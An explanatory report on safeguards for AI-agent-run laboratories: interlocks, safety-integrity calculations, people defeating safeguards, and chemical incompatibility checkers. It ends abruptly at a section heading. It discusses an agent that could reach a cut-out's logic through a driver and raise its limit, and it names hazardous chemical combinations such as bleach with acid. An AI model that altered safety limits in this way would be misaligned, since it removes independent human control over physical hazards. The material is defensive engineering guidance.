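# Engineered interlocks and AI hazard judgment in AI-controlled experiments

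## What happens when an AI agent runs an experiment, and where can it be stopped?

In an AI-controlled experiment, an AI model acts as an agent. It chooses an action, sends the command to laboratory instruments through a software tool, observes the result and continues. The instruments can include pipetting robots, furnaces, lasers and microscopes, and some of what they handle can catch fire, burst or poison people. Fixed engineering and the model's own reasoning about danger can each prevent a bad command from causing an accident. The fixed engineering includes interlocks, which are devices or fixed logic that stop an action when a set condition holds, whatever the controller commands.

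*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) dates the first direct control of laboratory equipment by an AI system to 1990, and traces the design of the modern self-driving laboratory to Eve, a drug-screening robot of the 2010s. In such a laboratory, software chooses an experiment, automated instruments carry it out, and the software uses the results to choose the next one. Until recently, people still configured the instruments, defined the procedure and set the rules for improving it. An agent built on a language model can also write the procedure, including one that the people who installed the safety equipment did not foresee. One danger King lists is that such systems could "connect scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions". *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories*, a 2024 perspective article, describes possible accidents ranging from near-misses to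 catastrophic failures.

### What agents do today, and what people still do

The fullest example so far is AutoDNA, a molecular biology laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which its builders described in *Nature* in November 2026. A user types a request in ordinary language, and a planning agent calls on other agents to search the literature, manage reagents, design the procedure, write the code and run more than 20 types of instrument. The longest demonstration stored digital data in 78 strands of DNA and read it back without error. It took 11,382 hardware operations over about 203.5 hours, according to 网易科技's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of the paper. That is roughly one operation a minute. People mostly cleared waste, and restocked reagents and consumables when the system prompted them.

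*Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) points out that, over the whole project, people also built and configured the laboratory, prepared reagents, stepped in at a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. Turner also reports a dispute over supervision, in which the synthetic biologist Julius Lucks objected that once the operation is running "you're not in the loop". Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's builders, answered that the laboratory would need a dedicated safety and security plan, with explicit human authorization steps and the ability to monitor and pause experiments in progress.

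Some of that exchange concerns misuse, in which someone intends harm and the remedy is to screen people and proposed experiments. The subject here is accidents, in which an error by the agent, a person or a machine causes unintended harm.

At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, robots mix, bake and measure new battery materials through the night, and an AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next round. People still set the direction of research. Work stops when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out. The robots cannot always reset themselves, so a graduate student gets an alert, logs in from bed, looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the fault (Sisson, 2026, *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*).

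Agents have also moved beyond liquids at room temperature. 机器之心's *惊！AI开始亲自动手做实验了* (2026) reports that Google researchers described their home-built furnace, which grows thin crystals from hot gas, to the model Gemini 3 Deep Think. Within minutes the model produced a recipe and the machine code to run it, and three semiconductors grew as single layers on the first attempt. A material that was harder to grow took more human work. Google's research system Co-Scientist generated 272 candidate recipes, and people chose among the best-ranked ones and refined them over 25 rounds. Even then, only 11.5% of early repeats succeeded. The researchers traced the failures to a poor seal that let oxygen in, and they raised the success rate to 68% by cleaning the tube, replacing the seals and improving maintenance.

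Claims of full autonomy need some care. Canty, Bennett and colleagues note in *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs* that "no human intervention" often doesn't count restocking and maintenance. These exceptions matter for safety because the person restocking a machine can put the wrong bottle in a slot, and the agent will keep issuing commands for the bottle it expects.

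### One command, from goal to pipette

A request to an AI agent passes through a plan, a protocol, code, a device driver and an actuator before it causes a physical event. An experiment at Google illustrates this chain. In *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, Delley, Coller and colleagues (2026) describe VERID, a layer of software they built between agents and a pipetting robot. They tested it on dyes and water, which are cheap and harmless.

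**Goal and plan.** The goal was to bring four dye stocks to a set colour strength. Each trough held 15.7 mL and the target volume was 12 mL, which left little room to keep adding water until the colour was right. The agent planned to add water, measure, remove some liquid and dilute again. Either the model or a human reviewer can drop the plan at this stage with almost no loss, because nothing has moved yet.

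**Protocol.** A protocol turns the plan into ordered steps with quantities. A second model or a program can check those steps and object. In *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* (2026), one model breaks a sentence such as "shake at 300 rpm for 30 seconds" into its parameters, and a model from another company checks that the steps are complete, consistent and in order. Fixed rules then produce the commands for each well (a small cup in a plastic plate). In a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, GPT-5 designed protein-making experiments, and fixed software tested whether each design was sound and whether the robots could physically perform it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*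 reports more than 36,000 reaction mixtures in two months, a scale that gives a reason to automate the check.

**Code.** VERID keeps a digital twin, a running record of where every item on the robot's deck is and what it contains. Before any code reaches the robot, the software runs it against a copy of this record. In the dye experiment, the agent wrote a command to lower all eight pipette tips into one trough. A fixed check in the simulator rejected the command because eight tips span at least 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long. The agent then mixed with seven tips and took samples in two passes of four. AutoDNA runs a similar simulation, and in one case a fixed check caught agent-written code that would have read a sample's fluorescence before the sample was in the instrument.

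A **driver** translates a command such as "move to this height" into the signals that a particular make of instrument accepts, and it can refuse values outside the instrument's range. According to Anthropic, most laboratory devices do not communicate with each other, and specialists spend weeks or months connecting them. In August 2026, Anthropic opened a preview of a shared specification that lets agents operate these devices. As devices become easier to connect, more agents will reach more equipment, and each laboratory has to decide which limits to put in the driver.

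**Actuator and process.** The actuator is the motor, valve or heater that carries out the command. A door switch can still cut its power. Once the actuator has acted, there is no command left to block, and only sensors can show what is happening. In another VERID trial, the agent was diluting dyes twofold at each step, with the pipette tips at the very bottom of the wells. The code passed the simulation, as all VERID code must before it runs, but three of the dyes thinned by a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.5 per step. The agent hypothesized poor mixing. A person watching side-view video found that dense dye was settling at the bottom and that some tips were partly blocked because they were pressing against the floor of the well. Raising the tips by 1.5 mm and mixing through the full depth brought the factor to between 1.92 and 1.99.

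A gap between the recorded dose and the real one spoils a measurement when the liquid is dye, but it could hurt somebody when the liquid is a reagent that reacts violently. Stopping the experiment early wastes little but relies on predictions about the equipment. A later stop can use measurements instead, though the flask may already be hot by then.

### Four safeguards

In a simple hypothetical case, an agent must drip one liquid into a stirred flask of another, and the reaction gives off heat.

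A safety instrumented system consists of sensors, a logic unit and actuators that engineers keep separate from normal control, and it brings equipment to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. On the flask, it might be a second thermometer wired to a valve that shuts off the dripping liquid when the flask reaches 80 °C. Because it responds only to the sensor reading, it works the same way whether the agent made a mistake, a pump stuck or somebody loaded the wrong bottle, as long as the problem raises the temperature. It can't respond to a toxic gas unless someone has fitted a gas sensor. Engineers rate these safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), one of four bands that limit how often a function may fail when needed.

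An incompatibility checker looks up whether substances react dangerously when mixed. The simplest kind takes a pair of names as input. It can reject the two liquids while the experiment is still a plan, but it cannot detect that a bottle's contents don't match its label.

A permissive is a condition that must be true before an action may start, such as "stirrer running" before dosing. Without stirring, the added liquid can collect unreacted and then react all at once. An authorization gate is software that lets a command reach an instrument only after a fixed check or a human has approved it. Research groups have put gates in front of agent-run trapped-ion and chromatography equipment. VERID's simulation is a gate that also compares the command with the current state of the deck. This makes it a runtime monitor, a program that checks each proposed action against the current state and passes,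 changes or blocks it.

Hazard judgment is the model's own inference, learned in training, about whether a plan or situation is dangerous. It can draw on the whole context, including the request, the protocol, the literature, yesterday's log, and a remark that the solvent smelled odd. No other safeguard is as broad, and hazard judgment can apply to hazards nobody wrote a rule for. In Google's furnace work, researchers asked for a safer starting material than titanium tetrachloride, which is toxic and sensitive to air, and Co-Scientist proposed hexachloroethane. In that case, people asked the model to consider safety, but agents can also halt work without being prompted by a person. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Arai, 2026) describes agents that can stop or redirect one another's investigations. When a drifting signal cast doubt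 on a result that agreed with their theory, they treated the result as inconclusive and revised the measurement. They were judging evidence, so this example doesn't show whether they would stop for a hazard.

### Misses, false blocks and safe states

A safeguard can fail by letting a hazardous action through (a miss) or by stopping a harmless one (a false block). Blocking every command would prevent all misses, but the laboratory would then produce nothing, and researchers with deadlines would have good reason to switch the safeguard off.

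Even a low rate of false blocks can interrupt a long run often. If a safeguard on AutoDNA's 11,382-operation run wrongly stopped one harmless operation in a hundred, it would interrupt the run about 114 times, or once every hour and three quarters, day and night. If ten of the operations were truly hazardous and the safeguard caught all ten, more than nine stops in ten would still be false, and the student answering the alerts would soon learn to assume they were false. At one false block in a thousand, the run would stop about every 18 hours, which a small team could manage. A safeguard's miss rate therefore means little without its false-block rate.

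The safe state is the condition equipment is put in when something goes wrong, and it sometimes requires keeping parts of the equipment running. For a jammed rack, stopping is usually enough. In the flask, cutting all power would also stop the stirrer and the cooling pump while the liquid already added went on reacting, so the safe state is dosing off, stirring on and cooling on. Somebody has to work this out for each piece of equipment before the experiment starts, because an agent that simply halts may leave the process in its most dangerous condition.

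### What may depend on the model

Fixed checks on the code can't settle whether every command is safe. Delley and colleagues argue that a command's safety "cannot be determined from the code alone", because it depends on the physical state of the equipment at that moment. This supports using safeguards that have more context. The model has the most context, but it also wrote the command that paired eight tips with a trough too short for them.

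A second check does not always add independent protection. In VERID, the agent consults the digital twin when it plans, and the simulator tests the plan against a copy of the same twin. If the twin lists the wrong liquid for a bottle, the plan and the test can both be wrong for the same reason. Engineers call a single fault that defeats several safeguards at once a common-cause failure. A separate thermometer in the flask would not share the twin's error. A designer therefore has to decide, for each hazard, how much can be left to the model and which safeguards have to work independently of it.

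## How does a safety instrumented system work, and how often does it fail?

A separate thermometer can protect against an overheating flask only if it and everything wired to it work when the flask overheats. Engineers have a standard way to estimate the chance that they will, which a simple heater can illustrate. Suppose an electric element warms an oil bath holding a flask, and an AI agent sets the temperature through the heater's ordinary controller. The oil should stay below 180 °C. At 200 °C it gives off vapour that can catch fire.

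### One safety function, part by part

The safety function cuts power to the heater if the oil reaches 180 °C. A temperature sensor in the oil sends a signal to a logic unit, which compares it with the limit. When the oil reaches the limit, a relay (an electrically operated switch) in the heater's supply line opens. If any of these parts fails, the heater stays on.

Engineers normally choose a relay that needs a current to hold it closed, so that a cut wire or a dead logic unit stops the heater. *Control systems*, guidance from the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), recommends this principle and warns that actuators, here the relay, are frequently the least reliable part of the chain. For instance, a relay's contacts can weld together, and then the logic unit can't open them. HSE also advises against trips that reset themselves. If the relay closed again whenever the oil cooled to 179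 °C, instead of staying open until a person came to look, the heater could cycle at its limit all night while the agent carried on with the experiment.

**Separation.** The cheapest cut-out would share the thermometer used by the heater's controller, but it would fail in an ordinary accident. If the thermometer slips out of the oil, it reads the air at 25 °C, so the controller turns the heater to full power and the cut-out does nothing. IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003), a standard for process plants, therefore requires the ordinary control system to be separate and independent enough not to compromise the safety function, unless the control system itself meets the standard.

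Independence covers software as well as wiring. Under IEC's definition, it must not be possible for a failure of the non-safety functions, or programming access to them, to cause a dangerous failure of the safety function. This matters a great deal when the controller is an agent, because if the agent can reach the logic unit through a driver and raise the limit from 180 to 280, the cut-out depends on the agent's good judgment. HSE describes a similar danger in remote diagnostic systems, which can alter a safety setting from outside the plant. A limit that a person sets by hand on a device with no data connection avoids the problem.

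IEC also limits how much anyone may rely on a control system that doesn't meet the safety standard. No one may assume that it has fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 11 years of continuous running, or that it reduces a risk by a factor of ten or more. HSE goes further and counts a control failure among the events that start an accident. Its example is an automatic sequence that meters out reagents, and agent-run chemistry consists largely of such sequences. If the wrong quantities could set off an unintended reaction, something other than the control system has to guard against it.

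**Response time.** The cut-out has to stop the temperature rise before the oil becomes dangerously hot. Suppose the oil warms at 6 °C per minute and the sensor, inside a steel sheath, lags by 30 seconds. When the sensor reads 180 °C, the oil is at 183 °C. The relay opens within a second, heat stored in the element adds perhaps 8 °C, and the oil peaks near 191 °C, 9 °C below the 200 °C limit.

If the same sensor is in a flask whose contents are heating themselves at 60 °C per minute, the lag makes it read 30 °C low, so the liquid is at 210 °C when the sensor reads 180 °C. Cutting the heater wouldn't help much, since the heat comes from the reaction. HSE calls such reactions particularly demanding because losing the stirring or the cooling can start a runaway. It recommends measuring the failure as directly as possible, for example by monitoring the stirrer's torque rather than its speed, because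 a shaft that has lost its blades still turns at the right speed.

### From a failure rate to an integrity level

A failed cut-out looks the same as a working one until the oil overheats, because neither does anything before then. The usual measure of reliability is the average probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the safety function will not work when it is needed. IEC standards give each safety integrity level (SIL) a range of PFD.

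| Level | Average PFD | Factor by which the function reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

SIL 4 functions are rare in process plants. The IEC advises designers who find they need one to consider making the process safer or adding other layers of protection.

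The PFD depends on how often the parts fail and how soon somebody finds out. Let λ be the rate of dangerous failures that stay hidden until a test, and T the time between proof tests, which are deliberate checks that the whole function still works. Straight after a successful test, the chance that the function is dead is zero. After a time t it is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt while λt is small. The chance climbs in a nearly straight line to λT, and the next test and any repair bring it back to zero. The average height of that line is half its peak:

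PFD ≈ λT/2

Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* derives this formula and gives an example with λ = 2×10⁻⁶ failures per hour. Testing once a year (every 8,760 hours) gives a PFD of 0.00876, which is just inside SIL 2. If the owner tests the same device every five years instead, the PFD rises to about 0.044, which is SIL 1.

A PFD of 0.009 means that the heater runs unprotected for an average of 77 hours a year. Those hours all fall in the rare years when the device fails, each of which has about six months without protection. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that such a device would pass about 56 yearly tests before it failed one. A laboratory with a single cut-out therefore can't learn the failure rate from its own records, but a laboratory with 25 should expect a failed test about every two years.

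The designer adds the PFDs of the sensor, the logic unit and the relay to get the PFD of the complete function. If the relay alone has a PFD of 0.02, the function's PFD is at least 0.02, even with a logic unit sold as "SIL 3". HSE says that a designer who uses components with a quoted SIL still has to confirm the SIL of the whole function.

How thorough a test is matters as much as when it is done. Turning the limit down below the present oil temperature and listening for the relay is an easy way to test the logic and the relay, but it doesn't reveal a sensor that reads 20 °C low when the oil is hot. HSE wants tests to cover the whole system, end to end, under the conditions expected at the trip. Suppose the yearly check can find only 80% of the dangerous failures, and the rest stay hidden for the device's ten-year life. The average probability of failure on demand is then about 0.025, with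 0.007 from the failures the check can find and 0.0175 from those it can't, which is SIL 1 again.

The formula suits safety functions that are rarely needed, which HSE takes to mean no more than once a year. An agent that explores new conditions could trigger a cut-out far more often. If the oil overheats once in ten years, a cut-out with a PFD of 0.009 will fail to stop a dangerous overheating about once in 1,100 years. If the agent drives the oil to the limit every month, almost every hidden failure of the cut-out will be followed by an overheating before the next yearly test, and the cut-out will fail to stop one about every 60 years.

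For functions in frequent use, the standard sets the SIL by dangerous failures per hour instead. PR electronics, a manufacturer of safety components, lists 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ per hour as SIL 1 and 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ as SIL 2. The cut-out that reached SIL 2 with yearly tests has a rate of 2×10⁻⁶ per hour, so it is only SIL 1 when an agent triggers it every month. IEC requires owners to compare the actual number of demands with the number the designer assumed, so someone has to count the trips, including those after which the experiment continued without harm.

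### Why a second device helps less than it should

When a heater has two complete cut-outs and either can stop it, protection is lost only if both have failed at the same time. If their failures were wholly independent, two devices with yearly tests and the same λ would have a combined PFD of about 0.0001, about 86 times lower than that of one device.

Devices in real pairs share causes of failure. A technician may calibrate both sensors with the same faulty reference, or oil may creep into both connectors. *Simplified formulae for complex architectures* (Groot, 2025) gives the PFD of such a pair as (4/3)p² + βp, where p is the PFD of one device and β is the fraction of dangerous hidden failures that have a common cause. With p = 0.00876 and β = 5%, independent failures contribute 0.0001 and common causes contribute 0.00044, about four fifths of the total. The total is about 0.0005, which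 is in the SIL 3 band.

A β of 5% is probably too low. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015) proposes values of 11% to 20% for different types of equipment, based on a review of some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. A standard industry handbook had given 5% to 7%. For sensors that measure temperature, pressure, level or flow, the proposed value is 15%. With that figure the pair's PFD is about 0.0014, so the pair drops to SIL 2 and its PFD is only six times lower than one device's. The installations differed widely, and some had no common-cause failures in certain groups of equipment. A laboratory can probably do better than the average by using two different kinds of sensor, mounting them in different places and having different people calibrate them.

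A second device also causes more false trips, because either one can stop a harmless run. If each trips falsely once in ten years, the pair will do so about every five years. Three devices with a two-out-of-three vote avoid most of these stops, because one faulty sensor can neither trip the heater nor prevent a trip. However, they protect somewhat less well than a pair in which either device can trip the heater. With β at 5%, the PFD of the three devices is about 0.0007 by Lundteigen and Rausand's formula and 0.0012 by Groot's, which gives more weight to shared failures. The first result falls in SIL 3 and the second in SIL 2, which suggests how imprecise such estimates are.

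### What goes wrong in practice

Norway's offshore regulator publishes results from proof tests on real installations (Havtil, 2026). Averaged across installations in 2025, fire detectors failed 0.2% of their tests and gas detectors 0.5%. Emergency shutdown valves on risers (the pipes that connect a platform to the seabed) failed 1.6%, above the industry norm of 1%, and pressure relief valves failed 2.5%. If failures build up evenly between tests, the average PFD is about half of each figure. The valves, which have to move, failed more often than the detectors, which fits HSE's warning about actuators.

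These are good results from a regulated industry, but even there maintenance falls behind. The backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed installations nearly doubled from 2024 to 2025, and several installations missed their own schedules for safety-critical work. In factories, SOE, a British society of engineers, reports that periodic checks on interlocks and emergency stops don't always happen.

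**Wrong specifications and later changes.** No proof test can find a limit that was wrong from the start. The best-known evidence on such errors is HSE's *Out of control* (2003), a study of accidents and near-accidents involving control systems. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, it covered 34 incidents and assigned each a primary cause:

| Primary cause | Share of the 34 incidents |
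|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

Nearly two thirds of the failures were therefore in place before the equipment went into service. The sample is small, and HSE has not changed the incident analysis since the first edition of 1995, though it maintains that the lessons still hold. The study also covers control systems in general, and it can't give a failure rate because it counts incidents but not the systems that worked. It still shows how much the λT/2 formula leaves out. IEC calls errors of this kind systematic failures. Only a change to the design, the procedure or some other underlying cause removes them, and IEC notes that engineers usually can't quantify them.

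Self-driving laboratories are especially exposed to this problem because they are designed to change their procedures. Suppose the agent switches to a reagent that decomposes violently at 150 °C. The cut-out at 180 °C still passes every proof test and still has a PFD of 0.009, but it doesn't protect against the new hazard. In a chemical plant, engineers can review the limits when the recipe changes, whereas an agent may change the recipe several times a night. The laboratory can either set its limits for the most sensitive material the equipment will ever hold or restrict the agent to the materials the limits were chosen for.

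People also deliberately bypass safeguards. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, a survey by Germany's statutory accident insurers, asked 839 people, mostly workplace safety specialists, about the companies they knew. On average, they estimated that safeguards were defeated on 27.2% of machines, temporarily on 17.2% and permanently on 10%. In the chemical and raw materials sector, the total was 22.4%. An earlier German survey, which DGUV also describes, put the figure at 37% or more. Both surveys report experts' impressions of factory machines, and the later one recruited respondents partly through trade fairs and social media, so the percentages can't be applied directly to laboratories. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) gives an estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year in a news item on the later survey, but that estimate must rest on other data, because the survey asked whether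 defeated safeguards had ever caused an accident, not how many.

The reasons for defeating safeguards apply to agent-run laboratories better than the percentages do. Respondents most often named troubleshooting (63.3%), setting up (52.1%) and repair (51.1%), tasks where people need to see the machine move. People also enter agent-run laboratories mainly for these tasks. A tired student may want to watch the arm move with the door open, and the agent may still be sending commands. Respondents estimated that 33% of machines had defeated safeguards where superiors tolerated the practice, against 22.9% elsewhere. The estimate was also higher at companies with fewer than 50 employees (37.1%) than at large ones (23.1%), and most research groups are small.

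Short, regular bypasses can add as much unprotected time as hardware failures. The cut-out with a PFD of 0.009 is out of action for an average of 77 hours a year. Bypassing it for an hour and a half each week with the heater on adds about the same number of unprotected hours. IEC requires the specification to state how people will clear a bypass, and suggests an alarm while one is active. HSE recommends that owners authorize, record and review every override. In an agent-run laboratory, it would be sensible for the bypass switch to also block the agent's commands, so that only the person at the machine can move it.

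### The same devices on a laboratory bench

The IEC wrote its standard for industry. The catalogue entry for the later edition, IEC (2016), lists oil and gas, chemicals, pharmaceuticals, power generation and mining as example applications. Laboratory equipment does similar jobs, but much of it comes without a stated failure rate.

**Enclosure doors** are the most likely to have a rated interlock. An interlock that stops a robot when somebody opens its door counts as machine safety equipment, so manufacturers can rate it under machinery standards with either a SIL or a "performance level" from a to e. Both ratings limit the dangerous failures per hour. The rating has to cover the whole chain, from the door switch to whatever stops the motor. A switch that only sends a signal to the laboratory's scheduling software has no meaningful rating, because the software can crash or fail to act on the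 signal. Doors are also bypassed most often. In the German survey, 45.4% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, compared with 14.9% for devices such as light barriers.

Manufacturers sell **over-temperature cut-outs** with a SIL for industrial furnaces, but the cut-out in an ordinary laboratory oven or hotplate usually has none. An unrated cut-out may work well, but the designer has no failure rate λ to use in the formula. A cautious designer would assume that it reduces risk by a factor of less than ten, as IEC does for ordinary control, and would add a rated cut-out where a fire could hurt somebody. The laboratory should still test the unrated one by warming its sensor past the limit and checking that the heater loses power.

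**Airflow switches** on fume hoods and ventilated enclosures usually have no SIL, and many only sound an alarm, which makes the person who hears it part of the safety function. HSE assumes that an operator fails to respond correctly one time in ten, or at best one time in a hundred with exceptional care over alarms and training. An alarm that sounds in an unattended laboratory does not protect someone who walks in later and did not hear it. If the switch also closes the gas valve, the laboratory has an automatic safety function whose PFD a designer can estimate. The switch should measure airflow directly, because a fan can keep turning when the duct is blocked.

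**Pressure relief** has no SIL in the ordinary sense, because IEC treats relief valves as mechanical protection, a separate layer from safety instrumented systems. A spring-loaded valve needs no electricity or software, so it shares few faults with the agent, the controller or the cut-out, which is why HSE recommends relief valves as a form of diverse protection. A single physical cause can still disable both layers, as in IEC's example of material that plugs both the relief valve and the pressure sensor. Some vessels instead have a bursting disc, a thin sheet that breaks at a set pressure. Nobody can test the installed disc because it works only once, so the laboratory has to rely on samples from the same batch and replace the disc on schedule. Havtil's 2.5% failure rate for relief valves comes from valves that crews regularly test, so a laboratory that has never tested its own should assume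 a higher rate.

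## How do chemical incompatibility checkers decide, and what do they miss?

An incompatibility checker assesses a planned mixture before it is made, whereas a cut-out or relief valve acts only after a vessel has begun to heat up or build pressure. Two free American tools, CAMEO Chemicals and the Chemical Reactivity Worksheet, use the same method. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) developed both with the Environmental Protection Agency. They mainly serve people who store chemicals or respond to spills, which explains much of how they behave in a laboratory.

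### From names to groups to hazards

Chemical incompatibility checkers sort substances into reactive groups, whose members have similar structures and tend to react in similar ways, and list the hazards for each pair of groups. Listing the hazards for every pair of chemicals would be impractical. *CRW 2.0*, Johnson and Farr's account of how NOAA rebuilt the Worksheet, estimates that a database of 6,000 substances would need up to 18 million entries, many of them for pairs with little or no published data.

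Suppose a plan combines p-toluidine with potassium permanganate. The tool first assigns each substance to its reactive groups. It classifies p-toluidine as an aromatic amine and permanganate as a strong oxidizing agent. CAMEO Chemicals' *Browse Reactive Group Datasheets* lists 68 groups, and a substance can belong to several. Acrolein, for instance, counts as both an aldehyde and an unsaturated hydrocarbon.

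The tool then looks up every pair of groups in a matrix. A plan with 20 substances has 190 pairs, and more pairs of groups if some substances belong to two or three groups.

Finally, the tool returns the hazards listed for each pair, such as heat, fire or explosion. The updated Worksheet also lists gases that the mixture may release, according to NOAA's *New tool predicts how 5,200 chemicals could interact*. CalPacLab's *Strong Oxidizing Agents Waste Compatibility*, a simpler chart of the same kind, lists heat, fire and toxic gas as the hazards of mixing strong oxidizing agents with amines.

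NOAA's staff filled the matrix from published literature, without new laboratory work. For each group they chose between four and ten simple compounds and searched for their dangerous reactions. They always included the smallest carbon-based molecules, such as methanol for the alcohols, because these are often the most reactive. They also assumed pure or concentrated substances. About two documented reactions were usually enough to flag a pair of groups. CAMEO Chemicals has 276 datasheets for aromatic amines and 174 for strong oxidizing agents, so a single flag between these two groups covers about 48,000 pairs of substances.

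When a checker finds no hazard, that is weaker evidence than when it flags one. CAMEO Chemicals' *Reactivity Documentation* gives "No known hazardous reaction" for thiocarbamates (a family that includes some pesticides) with aromatic amines, and explains that no evidence of one was found. Thiocarbamates were among the five worst-documented groups in Johnson and Farr's survey. The result may mean that the pair is harmless or that hardly anyone has studied it. A robot's software shouldn't record it as "safe".

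### Incident lists and single-substance checks

The Chemical Safety Library, an open collection of hazardous reactions, starts from incidents instead of groups. Stuart's *Mining the Chemical Literature to Support Lab Risk Assessments* traces it to two fires in one year at the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb. Chemists there were following a patent that combined sodium borohydride with an acid, which releases hydrogen. Powdered borohydride dissolved so fast that the mixture consistently caught fire. Pellets dissolved slowly enough to keep the hydrogen under control, but the patent didn't mention them. A group matrix rates powder and pellets the same because they are the same substance, while an incident report can record the difference.

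The library depends on volunteers, so a missing entry may mean only that nobody reported the accident. Durbin, Lee and colleagues (*Chemical Safety Library*, 2023) wrote software to find candidate entries in the reactivity profiles of PubChem, a public chemical database. Stuart notes that PubChem takes those profiles from CAMEO. If these entries are added to the library, the library and CAMEO will sometimes agree only because they share a source.

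Some lists name individual substances. The American Chemical Society's *Incompatible Chemicals*, for example, lists hydrogen peroxide as incompatible with aniline. p-Toluidine is aniline with one small group of atoms added, but a program searching that entry for "toluidine" finds nothing. A chemist would notice the resemblance, and a group matrix accounts for it by putting both chemicals in the same group.

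Early chemistry agents had a narrower check. Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, built ChemCrow, which gave the model GPT-4 a set of 18 tools, including one that ran syntheses on a robotic platform. Three of the tools dealt with safety:

- One compared a molecule with lists of chemical weapons and their precursors, which is a check against misuse.
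- Another looked up whether PubChem classed the molecule as explosive.
- The last summarized the molecule's hazards from PubChem, and GPT-4 could fill gaps in the data if it stated that it was doing so.

All three safety tools took one molecule at a time. Neither p-toluidine nor permanganate is classed as an explosive, so both would pass, and none of the tools would look up what happens when the two are mixed. Edison Scientific's *Molecules an AI agent for chemistry* describes a later agent, introduced in 2025, that can check official hazard classifications, but these also describe each substance on its own.

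### What the checker has to know about the robot

In its guidance *Chemical Reactivity Hazards*, OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, advises employers to identify which chemicals are present before checking which ones react. On a robot, identifying the chemicals is often harder than checking whether they react.

Names are a common source of error. CAMEO Chemicals' *P-TOLUIDINE* lists 21 names for one compound, and one of them, "tolylamine", could refer to any of three closely related compounds. A registry number (106-49-0 for p-toluidine) avoids this problem, and a barcode on the bottle avoids typing errors. Neither helps if the bottle contains the wrong chemical.

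The software also needs a running record of where each liquid has gone. Suppose the robot rinses a line with hydrochloric acid on Monday, sends the rinse to a waste bottle, and discards bleach into the same bottle on Tuesday. Tuesday's command lists only bleach and "waste". Unless the record shows that the waste contains acid, the checker has no pair to look up, and the bottle gives off chlorine. Tubing needs an entry too, because it holds the last liquid until something flushes it out.

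Liquids can also mix without a command. NOAA describes an accident in which a burning tank damaged two others. Their contents drained into a common area, where sodium hydrosulfide mixed with hydrochloric acid. That combination releases hydrogen sulfide, a highly toxic gas. A checker that looks only at the agent's commands would miss similar mixing on a laboratory bench, such as when two bottles leak into the same drip tray.

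Shipping rules offer a model for both problems. Under US Coast Guard regulations, reproduced by CustomsMobile, crews must treat an unlisted hazardous cargo as incompatible with every other cargo until the Coast Guard assigns it to a group. They must also separate the pipes of incompatible cargoes, either by removing a section and sealing the ends or by fitting a double barrier that reveals leaks. A laboratory could likewise block any bottle the software can't identify and give incompatible liquids separate lines and waste bottles. The Worksheet can also help with the choice of tubing, since version 4.0 covers common construction materials, according to JNIOSH's Japanese manual, *CRW (Chemical Reactivity Worksheet) Ver. 4.0 の使用方法*.

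A record of what went into a vessel goes out of date once the contents react. Johnson and Farr explain that the Worksheet doesn't predict reaction products in general, so it can't check those products against whatever the robot adds next. Someone has to enter the expected products. In an agent-run laboratory, that may be the agent, whose mistakes the checker is supposed to catch.

### What two names leave out

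NOAA's incompatibility checker omits reactions that happen only above 100 °C or above three atmospheres. This is suitable for chemicals in a storeroom, but a robot may heat a mixture to 150 °C, and a finding of no hazards doesn't apply at that temperature.

The order and speed of mixing also matter. Pouring water into concentrated sulfuric acid can make the water boil and spit acid, so chemists add the acid slowly to the water, but the pair of names is the same in both procedures. In the stirred flask described earlier, dripping one liquid into another over an hour may be safe when adding it all at once is not, and the matrix has no entry for the rate of addition.

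The matrix also leaves out catalysts and mixtures of three or more substances. Stuart quotes a CAMEO profile in which acetaldehyde was reacting with oxygen at −20 °C in the presence of a cobalt salt, and the mixture exploded when somebody stirred it. The matrix can flag acetaldehyde with oxygen, but it can't show that the cobalt salt or the stirring makes the mixture more dangerous. Johnson and Farr give the example of hydrofluoric acid and mercury oxide, which together form a powerful oxidizer. If organic material is also present, the chemist has to keep the mixture cold to avoid a runaway reaction. Extending the matrix to cover such cases would be a huge job, since 68 groups form 2,278 pairs but 50,116 sets of three, and there may be no published evidence for most of those sets.

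New compounds are a particular problem for self-driving laboratories, which often exist to make them. If a substance isn't in CAMEO's database, the user can choose a group for it, and software can help by recognizing parts of the molecule. ChemCrow had a tool that recognized such parts, though not as a safety check. NextMove Software (2015) presented a hazard checker that combined structural patterns with a group matrix and limits on physical properties such as boiling point. Even when a compound is assigned to the correct group, the matrix may miss reactions that need two reactive parts in the same molecule, because NOAA's representative compounds mostly had one each. It may also flag a compound whose other parts make it much less reactive than the rest of its group.

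### A false block in an oxidant screen

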